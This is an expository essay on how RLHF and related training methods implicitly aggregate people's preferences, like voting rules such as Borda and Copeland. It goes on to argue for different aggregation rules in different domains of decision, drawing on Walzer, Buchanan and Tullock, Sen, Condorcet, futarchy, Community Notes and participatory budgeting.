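Adjusting the policy can turn this modest lead into near-certainty. If the base model gave each answer a third of the time, training with β = 1 would produce B 50% of the time, and training with β = 10 would produce it 99% of the time. The result also depends on the base model. If it started out giving A 80% of the time, training with β = 1 would leave A at 79%.

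Borda can also overrule a larger majority than the village's thin one. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), five people rank colours. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, and two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red gets seven points and blue six, so training would favour red even though three of the five put blue first.

Critics of the Borda rule have long complained that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) applies this criticism to chatbots. Models that seem like "the safe average" may be bland because of the mathematics of the loss as well as deliberate safety training.

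### How majority labels change the winner

According to Halpern and colleagues, the developers of many prominent deployments replace the individual labels on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model, treating disagreement as noise. The reward model then learns only which answer won each pair. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests each one wins.

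| Answer | Average win rate, all labels | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 2 |
| B | 0.675 | 1 |
| C | 0.315 | 0 |

Taking the majority label, which an engineer might regard as routine data cleaning, changes the chatbot's recommendation from B to A and reduces the villagers' total benefit from 584 to 306.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, see majority labels as an improvement. They ask why RLHF works well in practice when theorists have shown that it violates many voting principles. One of these is Condorcet consistency, which requires a rule to choose any option that beats every other option in a majority vote. They prove that RLHF meets this requirement if each pair of answers has only one label, which they say is usual. Where pairs have several labels, using the majority choice as the label restores the guarantee.

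The result for single labels is weaker than it sounds, because the majority for each pair is just one person's choice. Suppose a different random villager labels each of the three pairs. The chance that A wins both of its comparisons is 0.51 × 0.51, or 26%, while the chance for B is 0.49 × 0.86, or 42%. C wins both 7% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 25% of the time. If an answer wins both of its comparisons, RLHF ranks it first, but that answer is more likely to be B than A, even though most villagers prefer A to each alternative. Xiao and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the scores follow the labels, which may not represent the population.

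### Near-duplicate answers

The language model writes the candidates in this kind of election, and it may write the same answer many times in slightly different words. These near-duplicates can change the result of a Borda count.

Suppose the model produces k versions of A that every villager regards as equally good. Each version ties with the others and does as well as before against B and C. If we add up win rates, each version of A scores 0.5 × (k − 1) + 1.02, and B scores 0.49 × k + 0.86. The scores are equal at 34 copies, and A overtakes B at 35, even though no villager has changed her mind. Making 35 copies of B instead would also put A ahead. B's lead comes from beating C so heavily, and extra copies of either A or B make C a smaller part of the comparisons.

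In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that the standard fit has this weakness even when the copies are only approximate. They also tested for it on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the annotators. Adding near-copies changed the standard reward model significantly more than it changed their alternative, which gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. With that weighting, the 35 versions of A would count roughly as one answer and B would win again.

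The fix requires somebody to choose a measure of how similar two answers are. "You should sell the field" and "You should not sell the field" differ by one word. A measure that treated them as nearly the same would be useless for aggregating opinions about whether to sell.

### Reward models that can't follow any rule exactly

The Borda theorem assumes that each answer can have its own score, but a real reward model also has to score answers that weren't in its training data. It calculates scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score changes others too. This can violate even unanimity, the weak Pareto condition in Arrow's theorem.

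A deliberately crude reward model might score answers by length alone, favouring either long answers or short ones. Suppose every annotator ranks a ten-paragraph answer to some question first, a one-paragraph answer second and a two-paragraph answer last. Minimising the loss makes the model favour long answers, because this gets two of the three comparisons right, and those two have the largest differences in length. The model then scores the two-paragraph answer above the one-paragraph answer, although every annotator prefers the shorter one.

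Real reward models use far richer features, but *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) showed that the problem persists for linear models, which score answers by a weighted sum of features. A broad family of loss functions, including Bradley–Terry's, can make such a model rank two answers in the opposite order to every annotator. Halpern and colleagues report that later work found the same failure in richer models. They don't expect annotators to be unanimous often, but respecting unanimous preferences matters as a minimum requirement because every standard voting rule meets it.

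### What a comparison leaves out

Comparisons give the developer only ordinal preferences. Suppose 90% of users slightly prefer one answer, by 0.22 points on their own Bradley–Terry scales, and 10% strongly prefer the other, by 10 points. The labels will split almost evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent. If the minority's preference grew from 10 points to 100, the average benefit of choosing their answer would rise from about 0.8 to 9.8, but the labels would hardly change. Procaccia and colleagues prove more generally that even with just two annotators, two answers and unlimited comparisons, no method can always recover people's average scores, and the error can be arbitrarily large.

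The same limit affects developers who want a rule other than the sum. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but the Nash product and maximin favour the first. A developer with only one comparison per person can't tell which answer is which, because an indifferent population looks the same as one that is evenly and bitterly divided. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can reveal the mix of views, and some researchers also use response times to help estimate how strongly people feel. A developer who expects to want a different rule for some topics therefore has to collect richer data from the start.

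Some preferences can't be expressed through pairwise comparisons. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study a single person who has several priorities for how an automated system should decide. In their running example, the trolley problem, the system must choose which of two groups to save. Someone might want it to save as many people as possible, to save her own family, and to avoid letting the harm fall disproportionately on any protected group. That last priority depends on what the system does in all the other cases, so an answer about one case can't express it. Flanigan and Si prove that the most extreme priorities of this kind can't be detected from the data, even if the developer knows they might exist. Someone who wants a chatbot to treat political parties evenly across thousands of conversations has a similar problem when an annotation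 form shows her one pair of answers at a time.

Forced choices also hide the difference between not caring and being torn. A person might not care whether a trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, and agonise over whether to save her mother or 1,000 strangers, but in both cases the data record only which option she picked. In simulations, wrongly assuming that people always answer decisively led to large errors on some measures and modest ones on others. Letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

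### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that doesn't use scores. Developers treat training as a game between two policies, each of which does well when people prefer its answers to the other's. They try to get close to a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent by training a model against versions of itself.

For a single prompt, the result is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. It always gives the answer that beats every other by majority, if there is one, and mixes answers if the majorities form a cycle. For the three housemates, it would choose the sofa, the oven and the washing machine a third of the time each. A reward model would have to score them equally or break the cycle arbitrarily. Cycles may be common. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with only three annotators, the chance of a cycle among the answers approaches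 100% as the number of answers grows.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the methods by the average benefit they deliver. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method actually achieves, in the worst case. For one village, choosing A gives a ratio of 584 to 306, or about 1.9. Their bounds assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to her own Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter η that measures how reliably choices follow utilities. For large η, the worst cases are roughly:

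| Method | No limit on drift from the base model | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between η and a multiple of η² | at least exponential in η, or unbounded for some ways of sampling pairs |
| Nash learning | η/2 | η/2 |
| Any method with one comparison per person | at least η/2 | at least η/2 |

When η = 5, people almost always pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0. At that value, every method has some population where it delivers at most about two-fifths of the benefit that full information would allow (a ratio of about 2.5). Nash learning matches this limit as η grows.

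*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that shares an author with the first, gives a milder account of RLHF's exponential loss. It traces the loss to a mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and the answers that the base model tends to give. In this analysis, which also caps extreme rewards, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion when the two match, and the loss grows with the size of the mismatch. A developer who collects fresh comparisons from the current model should therefore expect less distortion from RLHF than one who reuses old data.

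Despite its guarantee, Nash learning can fail to pick the best answer in a particular case. If the villagers always vote for the plan they prefer, it picks A, the plan with the lowest total benefit. The guarantee relies on people answering less consistently when their preferences are weak, so careful annotators who act on every slight preference remove information it depends on. If a villager with a one-point preference followed it only 73% of the time, and one with a nine-point preference nearly always did, B would beat A by 59% to 41% and Nash learning would choose B.

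### Voting on whole policies, and keeping several rewards

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, consider AI systems that take a series of actions affecting several people with different goals. They propose using voting rules to choose among complete policies, instead of adding up everyone's reward functions. When rewards are added up, doubling one person's rewards can change the combined result without changing her own favourite policy, so nobody can work out the right scale by watching what she does.

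This is difficult because there are too many policies to rank. A system with two possible actions in each of 100 situations has more than 10³⁰. Alamdari and colleagues instead represent all possible policies, including random mixtures, as points in a geometric shape. A policy's rank for a given person is the fraction of the shape's volume occupied by policies she likes less. This lets them adapt Borda and approval voting, though some calculations remain computationally hard.

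They also adapt the proportional veto core, a rule that protects minorities in proportion to their size. Roughly, a group with x% of the people can veto x% of the options. It can block a policy if all its members prefer at least (100 − x)% of the alternatives to that policy. If we apply this loosely to the village, the 49 people who rank A last can block A because they all prefer two of the three plans to it, and the 86 who prefer B to C can block C, but no group can block B.

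Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a method that learns a set of reward functions from pooled comparisons, where RLHF fits only one. The share of them that favours one answer over another matches the share of annotators who do. A chatbot could then sample from the set or show users several answers. In the village, one set that fits is 51% ABC, 35% BCA and 14% CBA. Sampling a ranking from it and giving the top answer would reproduce the random-voter rule. However, a set with 37% ABC, 14% ACB and 49% BCA matches every pairwise share just as exactly, and a chatbot sampling from that set would never recommend C, even though 14 villagers want C most.

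These methods are still mostly at the research stage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that work connecting some of them to voting theory exists only as preprints and isn't settled practice.

### One rule for every topic

The Bradley–Terry loss adds up comparisons about soup recipes and comparisons about abortion in the same way. The reward model can learn different answers for the two topics, but the formula settles disagreements about both by the same method. Fitting the model to all the labels moves the chatbot towards answers with broad appeal on both topics, while keeping only the majority label for each comparison moves it towards whatever most annotators prefer, even if that majority is only 51%.

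For soup, either approach is probably fine. On abortion, the first might produce an evasive answer that people on both sides find unhelpful, and the second might give everybody the view of a narrow majority. There may be good arguments for one of these approaches, or for another, but a model can be trained without anyone making them. Users can't infer the rule from a single answer, and the annotators may not resemble them. As the economics survey points out, pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors produce an implicit aggregation rule and "not society's preferences".

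Developers can use written principles to make a model treat topics differently. Anthropic researchers developed Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a list of principles and does some of the work that human annotators would otherwise do. Such a document can require neutrality on abortion and plain advice on soup, and outsiders can read it if the company publishes it. OpenAI's model spec is another example.

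Companies can use written principles and human comparisons together. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as the foundational technique of current alignment work, used by all the leading labs. However, one of the company statements it cites is about Bard, a chatbot Google has since replaced. The paper also says that Anthropic's researchers promoted approaches like Constitutional AI as a replacement for RLHF but continued to explore RLHF.

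Halpern and colleagues argue that a constitution moves the aggregation problem to the level of principles. Somebody has to combine people's views about which principles to include, and somebody or something has to decide what to do when two principles conflict. If a constitution calls for both honesty and respect for religious belief, a model asked whether a miracle happened still has to weigh one against the other.

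## Reasons to use different rules for different kinds of decision

Few people would call the three housemates inconsistent for voting on a purchase but leaving bedroom colours to each person. The argument for treating the world's preferences in a similar way has three steps:

1. Aggregation rules serve different values. Majority voting gives everyone an equal say, maximin protects whoever is worst off, and unanimity protects people from changes they object to.
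2. Decisions differ in which of these values matters most.
3. So no single rule is best for every decision.

The argument concerns procedures, so it works even for people who judge all results by a single standard. A utilitarian who knew exactly how much everyone cared about everything could accept both premises and still resist the conclusion, because she could apply the sum of values to every decision. She would usually leave the colour of Ines's bedroom to Ines, who cares about it most, without needing a separate rule for bedrooms. But nobody has that information, so a utilitarian has to pick a procedure, and a vote might serve her aims well for one decision and badly for another.

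Developers of machine learning systems similarly have to choose the measure of fairness that suits each use, because some of the standard measures are incompatible except in rare cases. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) discusses systems that help to decide who gets a loan or how long someone stays in prison.

Most of the disagreement is about the second step: whether decisions really differ in this way, and whether anyone can say how.

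### Walzer's spheres

In his 1983 book *Spheres of Justice*, the philosopher Michael Walzer argued that how people should distribute a good depends on what it means to them. For Americans, he thought, medical care should go to those who need it, punishment and honours to those who deserve them, university places to the talented, and wealth to those with skill and luck in the market. He called each area with its own rule a sphere, and he wanted to stop people from using success in one sphere to gain it in another. One of his examples is George Pullman, the maker of railway cars, who built a town around his factory and tried to control his workers' lives there as he controlled his machines.

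Walzer's criteria determine who gets what, whereas an aggregation rule combines what people want. The two are connected because a criterion can limit which questions people's preferences may settle. If a kidney should go to the patient who needs it most, a hospital shouldn't give it to someone else, however many people would prefer that. Preferences could still help to decide what counts as need, or how many transplants to pay for.

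Keeping the spheres apart would be especially hard for an AI with information about every part of a person's life. Demichelis (2022), in *Science Facing Interoperability as a Necessary Condition of Success and Evil*, argues that machine learning systems cross the boundaries between spheres because they search for any pattern that improves a prediction. He quotes the technology director of a Chinese credit-scoring company, who said that someone who plays video games for ten hours a day would count as idle, although it isn't clear whether the company's scores use such data. Demichelis thinks the problem would remain even if the predictions were accurate. If healthy eaters did perform better at work, for example, a candidate who had achieved more than her rivals could still reasonably object to losing a job because of her diet. Similarly, an AI that interviewed everyone about everything could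 give someone's vote on a school budget less weight because of what she had said about her debts.

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, reviewed Walzer's book for The New York Review of Books in April 1983 and denied that Americans share the meanings it relies on. Americans pay for some medical care for the old and the poor through taxes, but let the rich buy much better care. Dworkin thought this practice was consistent with treating medicine as a need, as a market good, or as a deliberate mix of the two. He argued that if justice only means following shared understandings, people who don't share one have nothing to appeal to except their own interests.

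In a reply printed in the New York Review of Books that July, Walzer said that people within one culture often disagree about how to interpret the meanings they share, but that some interpretations are better than others. He gave the example of a judge who decides a hard case by looking for the principles behind existing law. People from radically different cultures may instead have to negotiate, and "politics must sometimes substitute for justice." Dworkin answered that choosing the best interpretation requires a view of what justice demands apart from local custom, which Walzer had hoped to do without. Mullenix (1984) similarly complained in *The Limits of Complex Equality* that Walzer offers no clear method for resolving conflicts.

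Dworkin seems right that custom alone can't settle the criterion. But he never claimed that one criterion fits every good, and he pointed out that nobody wants to hand out punishments or Nobel prizes by lottery. The dispute therefore doesn't refute the second premise. It does make Walzer's account much less useful for assigning rules worldwide, because cultures would usually disagree, and he recommends only negotiation when they do.

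### The cost of losing a vote

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, propose a way of choosing voting thresholds that doesn't need shared meanings. They imagine someone choosing a rule before she knows which side she will be on in later votes. She has two costs to consider:

- External costs are the harm she expects from decisions that others make against her interests. They fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because she can then veto anything.
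- Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more people have to agree, and rise very steeply near unanimity, when each person can hold out for a larger share of the benefits.

She should want the threshold that makes the total as small as possible. Buchanan and Tullock drew general curves for the two costs, but a simple formula shows how the choice works. Let k be the share of the group that must agree, s the amount at stake for those who lose, and c the difficulty of reaching agreement:

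Total cost = s(1 − k) + ck²

Raising k slightly reduces the first cost at a rate of s and increases the second at a rate of 2ck. The total is smallest when these are equal:

k = s ÷ (2c)

If c is 100 and s is 100, the best threshold is 50%. If s rises to 160, the best threshold is 80%, with a total cost of 96, compared with 105 at 50%. Once s reaches 200, the formula gives unanimity.

Buchanan and Tullock thought it obvious that governments shouldn't use the same rule for everything. They wanted something close to unanimity for decisions that change people's established human or property rights. In their example, a city that wants to rezone a piece of land may need nearly all the neighbouring owners to agree. They expected people to accept a lower threshold for schooling, fire safety, mosquito control and policing. Buchanan didn't think people would choose unanimity for day-to-day political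 decisions (*James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values*, The Monkey Cage, 2017).

Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority, and thought requiring 51% of voters was hardly better than requiring 49%. But the difference is important, because if 49% is enough to pass a measure, two opposing groups can each pass their own, and the decision may never stay settled.

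In the model, AI could also change which threshold is best. If AI made it easier to interview people and draft compromises, c would fall. With s at 100, reducing c from 100 to 62.5 raises the best threshold from 50% to 80%, and reducing it to 50 makes unanimity best. Buchanan and Tullock argue in another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, that a rational person would always want unanimous consent if reaching decisions took almost no time or effort. However, easier conversation wouldn't stop people from holding out for a better deal, which Buchanan and Tullock expected to be the main difficulty near unanimity.

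The thresholds depend heavily on the shape of the curves. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, points out that external costs might stay high until nearly everyone must agree, and that persuading people might get easier as others come round. If external costs are s(1 − k²) and decision-making costs are ck, where k is the threshold, the total is lowest at one of the extremes, where it is either s (at 0%) or c (at 100%). Nguyen interprets 0% as leaving the matter to private choice. Buchanan and Tullock instead interpreted it as a rule that lets any single person act in the group's name, which they thought would be much worse than private choice. The argument for using different rules needs only that higher stakes push the threshold up, which they do in both versions.

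In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, Rae argues against giving unanimity a special status, because people can't avoid being vulnerable to others' authority and a universal right of consent is impossible. If 99 villagers want a flood wall and one vetoes it, the 99 live with the consequences of that one person's decision. Buchanan and Tullock can count this loss as a harm of failing to reach agreement. But then unanimity protects people only from what the group does, and they may suffer just as much from what it fails to do.

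The model also assumes that nobody can predict which side they will usually be on, so that everyone wants roughly the same rules. This assumption is a bigger problem for a worldwide scheme. Buchanan and Tullock admit that the model has little relevance to a society with sharp divisions of class, race or religion, if these produce predictable coalitions and one coalition has a clear advantage when people write the rules. They add that enough movement between groups can solve the problem. Across the world, though, most people know their nationality and roughly how rich they are, and can't easily change either. Someone in a rich country would probably want a high threshold for redistributing wealth between countries, and someone in a poor country a low one. Each could use the formula to work out which threshold to want, but it gives them no reason to agree on one.

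### Personal matters and Sen's paradox

*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) begins with a common objection to majority rule, that it is illiberal. In Sen's examples, you should be free to choose the colour of your own walls even if most of the community would prefer them white, and to sleep on your back or your belly however strongly your neighbours feel about it.

Counting how much people care doesn't always protect this freedom. Suppose a woman gains 50 points from having pink walls, and each of eight billion strangers loses a hundred-millionth of a point because they dislike the idea. The strangers' losses add up to 80 points, so the utilitarian rule would forbid the pink walls. An AI that asked everybody about everything would collect many tiny objections like these.

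Individual choice avoids the problem, but Sen showed that it conflicts with another principle that seems hard to reject. In his example there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, whom he calls Lewd and Prude. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |
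| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd would enjoy the book but would enjoy Prude's discomfort more. Prude would rather read it himself than let Lewd have it. Now compare the outcomes in pairs:

- If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, the decision is Lewd's, and he wants to read it. So "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
- If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, the decision is Prude's, and he doesn't want to. So "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
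- Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. By the weak Pareto condition, "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads".

Sen's theorem shows that no rule can accept all combinations of preferences, satisfy the Pareto condition, and give at least two people control over one personal choice each. Together, these requirements can produce a cycle in which every outcome ranks below some other, as Econlib shows. The utilitarian rule satisfies the Pareto condition, so it must sometimes override someone's control over a personal matter.

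If each man decides for himself, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, although both would prefer that Prude read it. People who value freedom of choice therefore have to accept that it can lead to outcomes that everyone affected likes less than an alternative. This is especially awkward for economists. According to *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), people who evaluate laws normally assume that any reasonable idea of social welfare will satisfy the Pareto principle.

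One reply is to ignore some of the preferences. According to a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), Lewd's desire to corrupt Prude is stronger than his desire to enjoy the book. If we count only each man's preference about his own reading, Lewd wants to read the book and Prude doesn't, so their preferences don't conflict. The passage also calls Prude reading the book their "joint first preference", which overstates their agreement, since Prude would most like nobody to read it.

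Alternatively, the men could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd won't. That is compatible with individual choice, but somebody would have to check that Prude had read it, since he would have an incentive to skim it. Another reply is to apply the Pareto condition only to the choice of a general code of rights, and not again to each book. Lewd and Prude might both prefer a society in which people choose their own reading, even if each dislikes some of the results.

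All three replies treat personal matters separately. The first goes furthest, because it would have an AI disregard some of what people sincerely say they want. That seems right for wall colours and sleeping positions, but designers would need a way to distinguish disapproval of someone's private life from a legitimate complaint about harm.

### Questions of fact

A vote on whether a bridge is safe differs from a vote on whether to paint it green because the safety question has a correct answer, which voters can get wrong. In 1785 Condorcet showed why majorities might be good at answering such questions. His theorem, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, covers majority votes between two options and assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and that voters' judgements are independent.

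Suppose 101 people vote, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

Probability = the sum, for j from 51 to 101, of (number of ways to choose j people from 101) × 0.6ʲ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ʲ

If 101 people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. With 11 voters, that falls to about 75%. But if each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of the 101 will be right just 2% of the time, so asking more people makes the majority less likely to be right when most are misinformed.

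The theorem gives a reason to follow the majority on factual questions that doesn't depend on fairness. It also implies that voters needn't count equally. If some people know much more about bridges than others, giving their judgements more weight makes the group more reliable. When people vote on the bridge's colour, there may be no right answer, and the case for giving everyone an equal say is much stronger.

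Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that the two assumptions conflict. Voters often rely on the same evidence, so they tend to be wrong at the same time. Suppose the evidence about the bridge is good three-quarters of the time and misleading the rest. Each voter has a 70% chance of being right when it is good and a 30% chance when it is misleading, which still averages 60%. But the majority of 101 people will almost always be right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it will be right about 75% of the time, and adding a billion voters won't help. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the idea of infallible crowds depends on unjustified assumptions, but they defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable, as in this example, where the group is right 75% of the time and an individual 60%.

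The economist Robin Hanson proposes completely separating questions of fact from questions of value. His system, futarchy, has the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Citizens elect representatives, who define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets then estimate which policies would raise it.

Each proposed policy has two markets in an asset that pays out according to welfare measured at a later date. Traders get their money back from the first market if the government rejects the policy, and from the second if it adopts the policy. If the prices imply a welfare score of 64 with the policy and 61 without it, the policy becomes law. People who know more can profit by correcting the price, so they gain influence without anyone having to identify them in advance.

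These prices can mislead when adopting a policy is itself a sign of trouble. If traders expect the government to close schools only in a severe epidemic, they will predict low welfare if it closes them, even if closing them would help. Deciding purely by price as soon as trading ends reduces this problem. Keeping values out of the betting is harder. Mass surveillance might raise measured welfare by reducing crime, but people also care about how a government achieves its aims. Representatives could include privacy in the measure, but they would have to decide in advance exactly how much extra crime to accept for each hour of privacy.

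### Agreement across divides in Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, deals with questions where political loyalties can affect how people judge the facts. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts that might mislead people, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. The system selects notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, because under a simple majority vote the political camp with more raters could control which notes are published.

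It does this by fitting a model to all the ratings:

Predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

X's Community Notes system estimates viewpoints from who rates which notes highly, without data on anyone's politics. If people on one side like a note and people on the other dislike it, the difference in viewpoint can explain the ratings, and the note gets a low helpfulness score. X shows a note with the post only if that score is high enough.

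Suppose 80 raters belong to one camp and 20 to another. One note pleases 95% of the larger camp and 5% of the smaller, while a second pleases 70% of each. The first has more support overall, 77% to 70%. But the system, leaving aside its adjustments for averages and generous raters, estimates how someone midway between the camps would rate each note. The second note does better on that estimate, with 70% to the first note's 50%.

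This rule suits its task because it shows no note by default, and people can still judge the original post for themselves. Many useful notes never appear because they get too few ratings or the camps can't agree on them. A parliament that has to pass a budget can't default to inaction so easily. Agreement between opponents also doesn't prove that a note is true, because both camps may share the same mistake.

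### Dividing a budget

A public budget can be divided between groups. Participatory budgeting, which began in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre in 1989, lets residents propose and vote on projects for part of a public budget. Many cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, which can leave a large minority with nothing.

Suppose 100 residents have €100,000 to spend, and every project costs €20,000. The 60 residents in the north all vote for the same five northern projects, and the 40 in the south all vote for the same two southern ones. Funding the most popular projects first would spend the entire budget in the north.

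The method of equal shares is a proportional rule that avoids this. It gives each resident an equal share of the budget, here €1,000, and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their combined shares. It starts with the project that costs each supporter the least. A northern project costs its 60 supporters about €333 each, so they can afford three. A southern project costs its 40 supporters €500 each, so they can afford two. The north gets 60% of the money and the south 40%, in line with their populations, without anyone having to draw a boundary between them. Wieliczka in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland used the method in 2023.

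Proportionality can be a poor guide when needs differ. If the south has no clean water, 40% of the money may be too little. A city could give southern residents larger shares, but it would have to justify comparing their needs with everyone else's. The method can also block expensive projects with broad support. For example, 70 residents who want a €100,000 clinic have only €70,000 between them. The city could put large projects to a separate majority vote, treating them as another domain.

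### Choices that people can't undo

Irreversibility is a reason to set a higher threshold, as the formula for Buchanan and Tullock's model can illustrate. Suppose someone who loses a vote loses 10 points a year for as long as the decision lasts, and c is still 100. If the group can correct a mistake after 10 years, s is 100 and the best threshold is 50%. If correcting it takes 16 years, the best threshold is 80%. At 20 years or more, the best threshold is unanimity. Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI should need more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures has a similar logic.

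However, a high threshold for action isn't always cautious. A coastal village that needs 80% support to build a sea wall may permanently lose its land while it argues. The threshold should therefore apply to whichever option closes off future choices, even when that option is doing nothing. This works in principle, but people may disagree about which option is irreversible, and whoever decides that also decides which side can win with a minority.

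Some theorists would put certain conditions ahead of preferences. *Democracy as a Governance Algorithm* (Staunæs, 2026) ranks the conditions an algorithm must meet to count as democratic. The first is that it keeps its material surroundings habitable, and the second is that the people it governs can interrupt and change what it does. The second condition is particularly relevant to irreversible choices, because being able to interrupt an algorithm gives people a chance to correct its mistakes.

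### Which rules people endorse

The arguments so far rely mostly on philosophers' and economists' reasoning. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked members of the public instead. They told American adults that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each of which would affect three groups of equal size. Depending on the version, the proposals would shorten waiting times, shorten journeys, lengthen lives or reduce the cost of a medical visit. Participants had to choose the "best compromise". One scenario offered these savings per visit:

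| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The utilitarian sum favours proposal two and the Nash product favours proposal three. The researchers generated thousands of scenarios by computer and selected cases where the two rules disagreed, so the results didn't depend on an example chosen by a philosopher. Some participants saw charts as well as numbers. One kind of chart showed the sum as an area, and another showed the product as a volume.

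People strongly preferred the Nash product. In the versions with charts, 67–76% of responses matched it and 11–18% matched the sum. The preference held even when participants saw only the area chart, which should have made the sum's choice look better. Without charts, 54% of responses matched the Nash product and 17% matched the sum. The remaining 29% were for the proposal that neither rule ranked first, which suggests that many people found the numbers hard to follow. When both rules ranked the same proposal first, participants without charts chose it only 42% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

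Participants also preferred the Nash product over maximin and over versions of the sum that penalize inequality. Moore and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people preferred raising the total over helping the worst off. People may therefore dislike both extremes and want a rule that considers everyone without ignoring the size of the gains.

The researchers gave the same task to several language models. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the Nash product even more strongly than people did. But in the main set of scenarios where the rules agreed, it did better than guessing only when the prompt described how to calculate the product. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

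For ordinary decisions, the two rules may not disagree often. When Moore and colleagues applied them to three existing datasets, the rules gave different answers in about 15% of cases in a collection of moral dilemmas and in 1% or less of cases in the other two. The researchers treat these figures as rough because they depend on how the data is turned into numbers.

The study supports the Nash product for sharing gains between groups, but it doesn't test whether people want different rules for different domains. Every scenario involved health services, and the question used the word "compromise", which may favour balanced outcomes. Someone who prefers the Nash product for medical costs might still want a mayor elected by majority vote. Moore and colleagues think different rules probably match people's intuitions in different circumstances. They also note that people in other countries may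 have different intuitions, which is important for any worldwide scheme.

### Candidate rules for each kind of decision

| Type of decision | Candidate rule | Reason | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods with their own purpose, such as kidneys for transplant | a criterion such as need, with votes only on how to define it | popularity has nothing to do with who should get the good | people disagree about what the good is for |
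| Routine public policy | majority vote | reaching wider agreement costs more than losing an occasional vote | the same minority may lose every time |
| Changes to basic rights or property | a high threshold | the losers could suffer severe harm | it protects unjust arrangements too |
| Personal matters | individual choice | billions of mild objections shouldn't outweigh one person's life | everyone affected may prefer a different outcome |
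| Questions of fact | a vote weighted by knowledge, or a betting market | it pools what people know | shared evidence can mislead everyone at once |
| Corrections to public information | agreement across political divides | the larger camp can't publish whatever it likes | it stays silent where the camps never agree |
| Public budgets | proportional division | minorities get a share | equal shares ignore unequal needs |
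| Gains shared between groups | Nash product | it leaves no group with almost nothing | someone has to say what each group would get without an agreement |
| Irreversible choices | a high threshold for closing off options | people can't correct a mistake later | doing nothing may also be irreversible |

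## What goes wrong when decisions are split into domains

Each rule in this table could suit its own domain and still work badly alongside the others, because the same people are affected by all the results. Someone also has to assign each decision to a domain, and that choice can affect the outcome more than anyone's vote.

### A majority that loses most of the votes

Suppose five people vote on three unrelated issues, each with two options, X and Y:

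| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Side they take on most issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| Voter 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| Voter 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Voter 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 | X, 3–2 |

Y wins every issue, yet three of the five voters side with X on two of the three issues and so lose on both. If X and Y were political parties and everyone voted for the party they agreed with more often, X would win the election despite holding the less popular position on every issue. According to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), Rae and Daudt named this Ostrogorski's paradox in 1976 and saw it as a dilemma between direct and representative voting, two equally desirable procedures.

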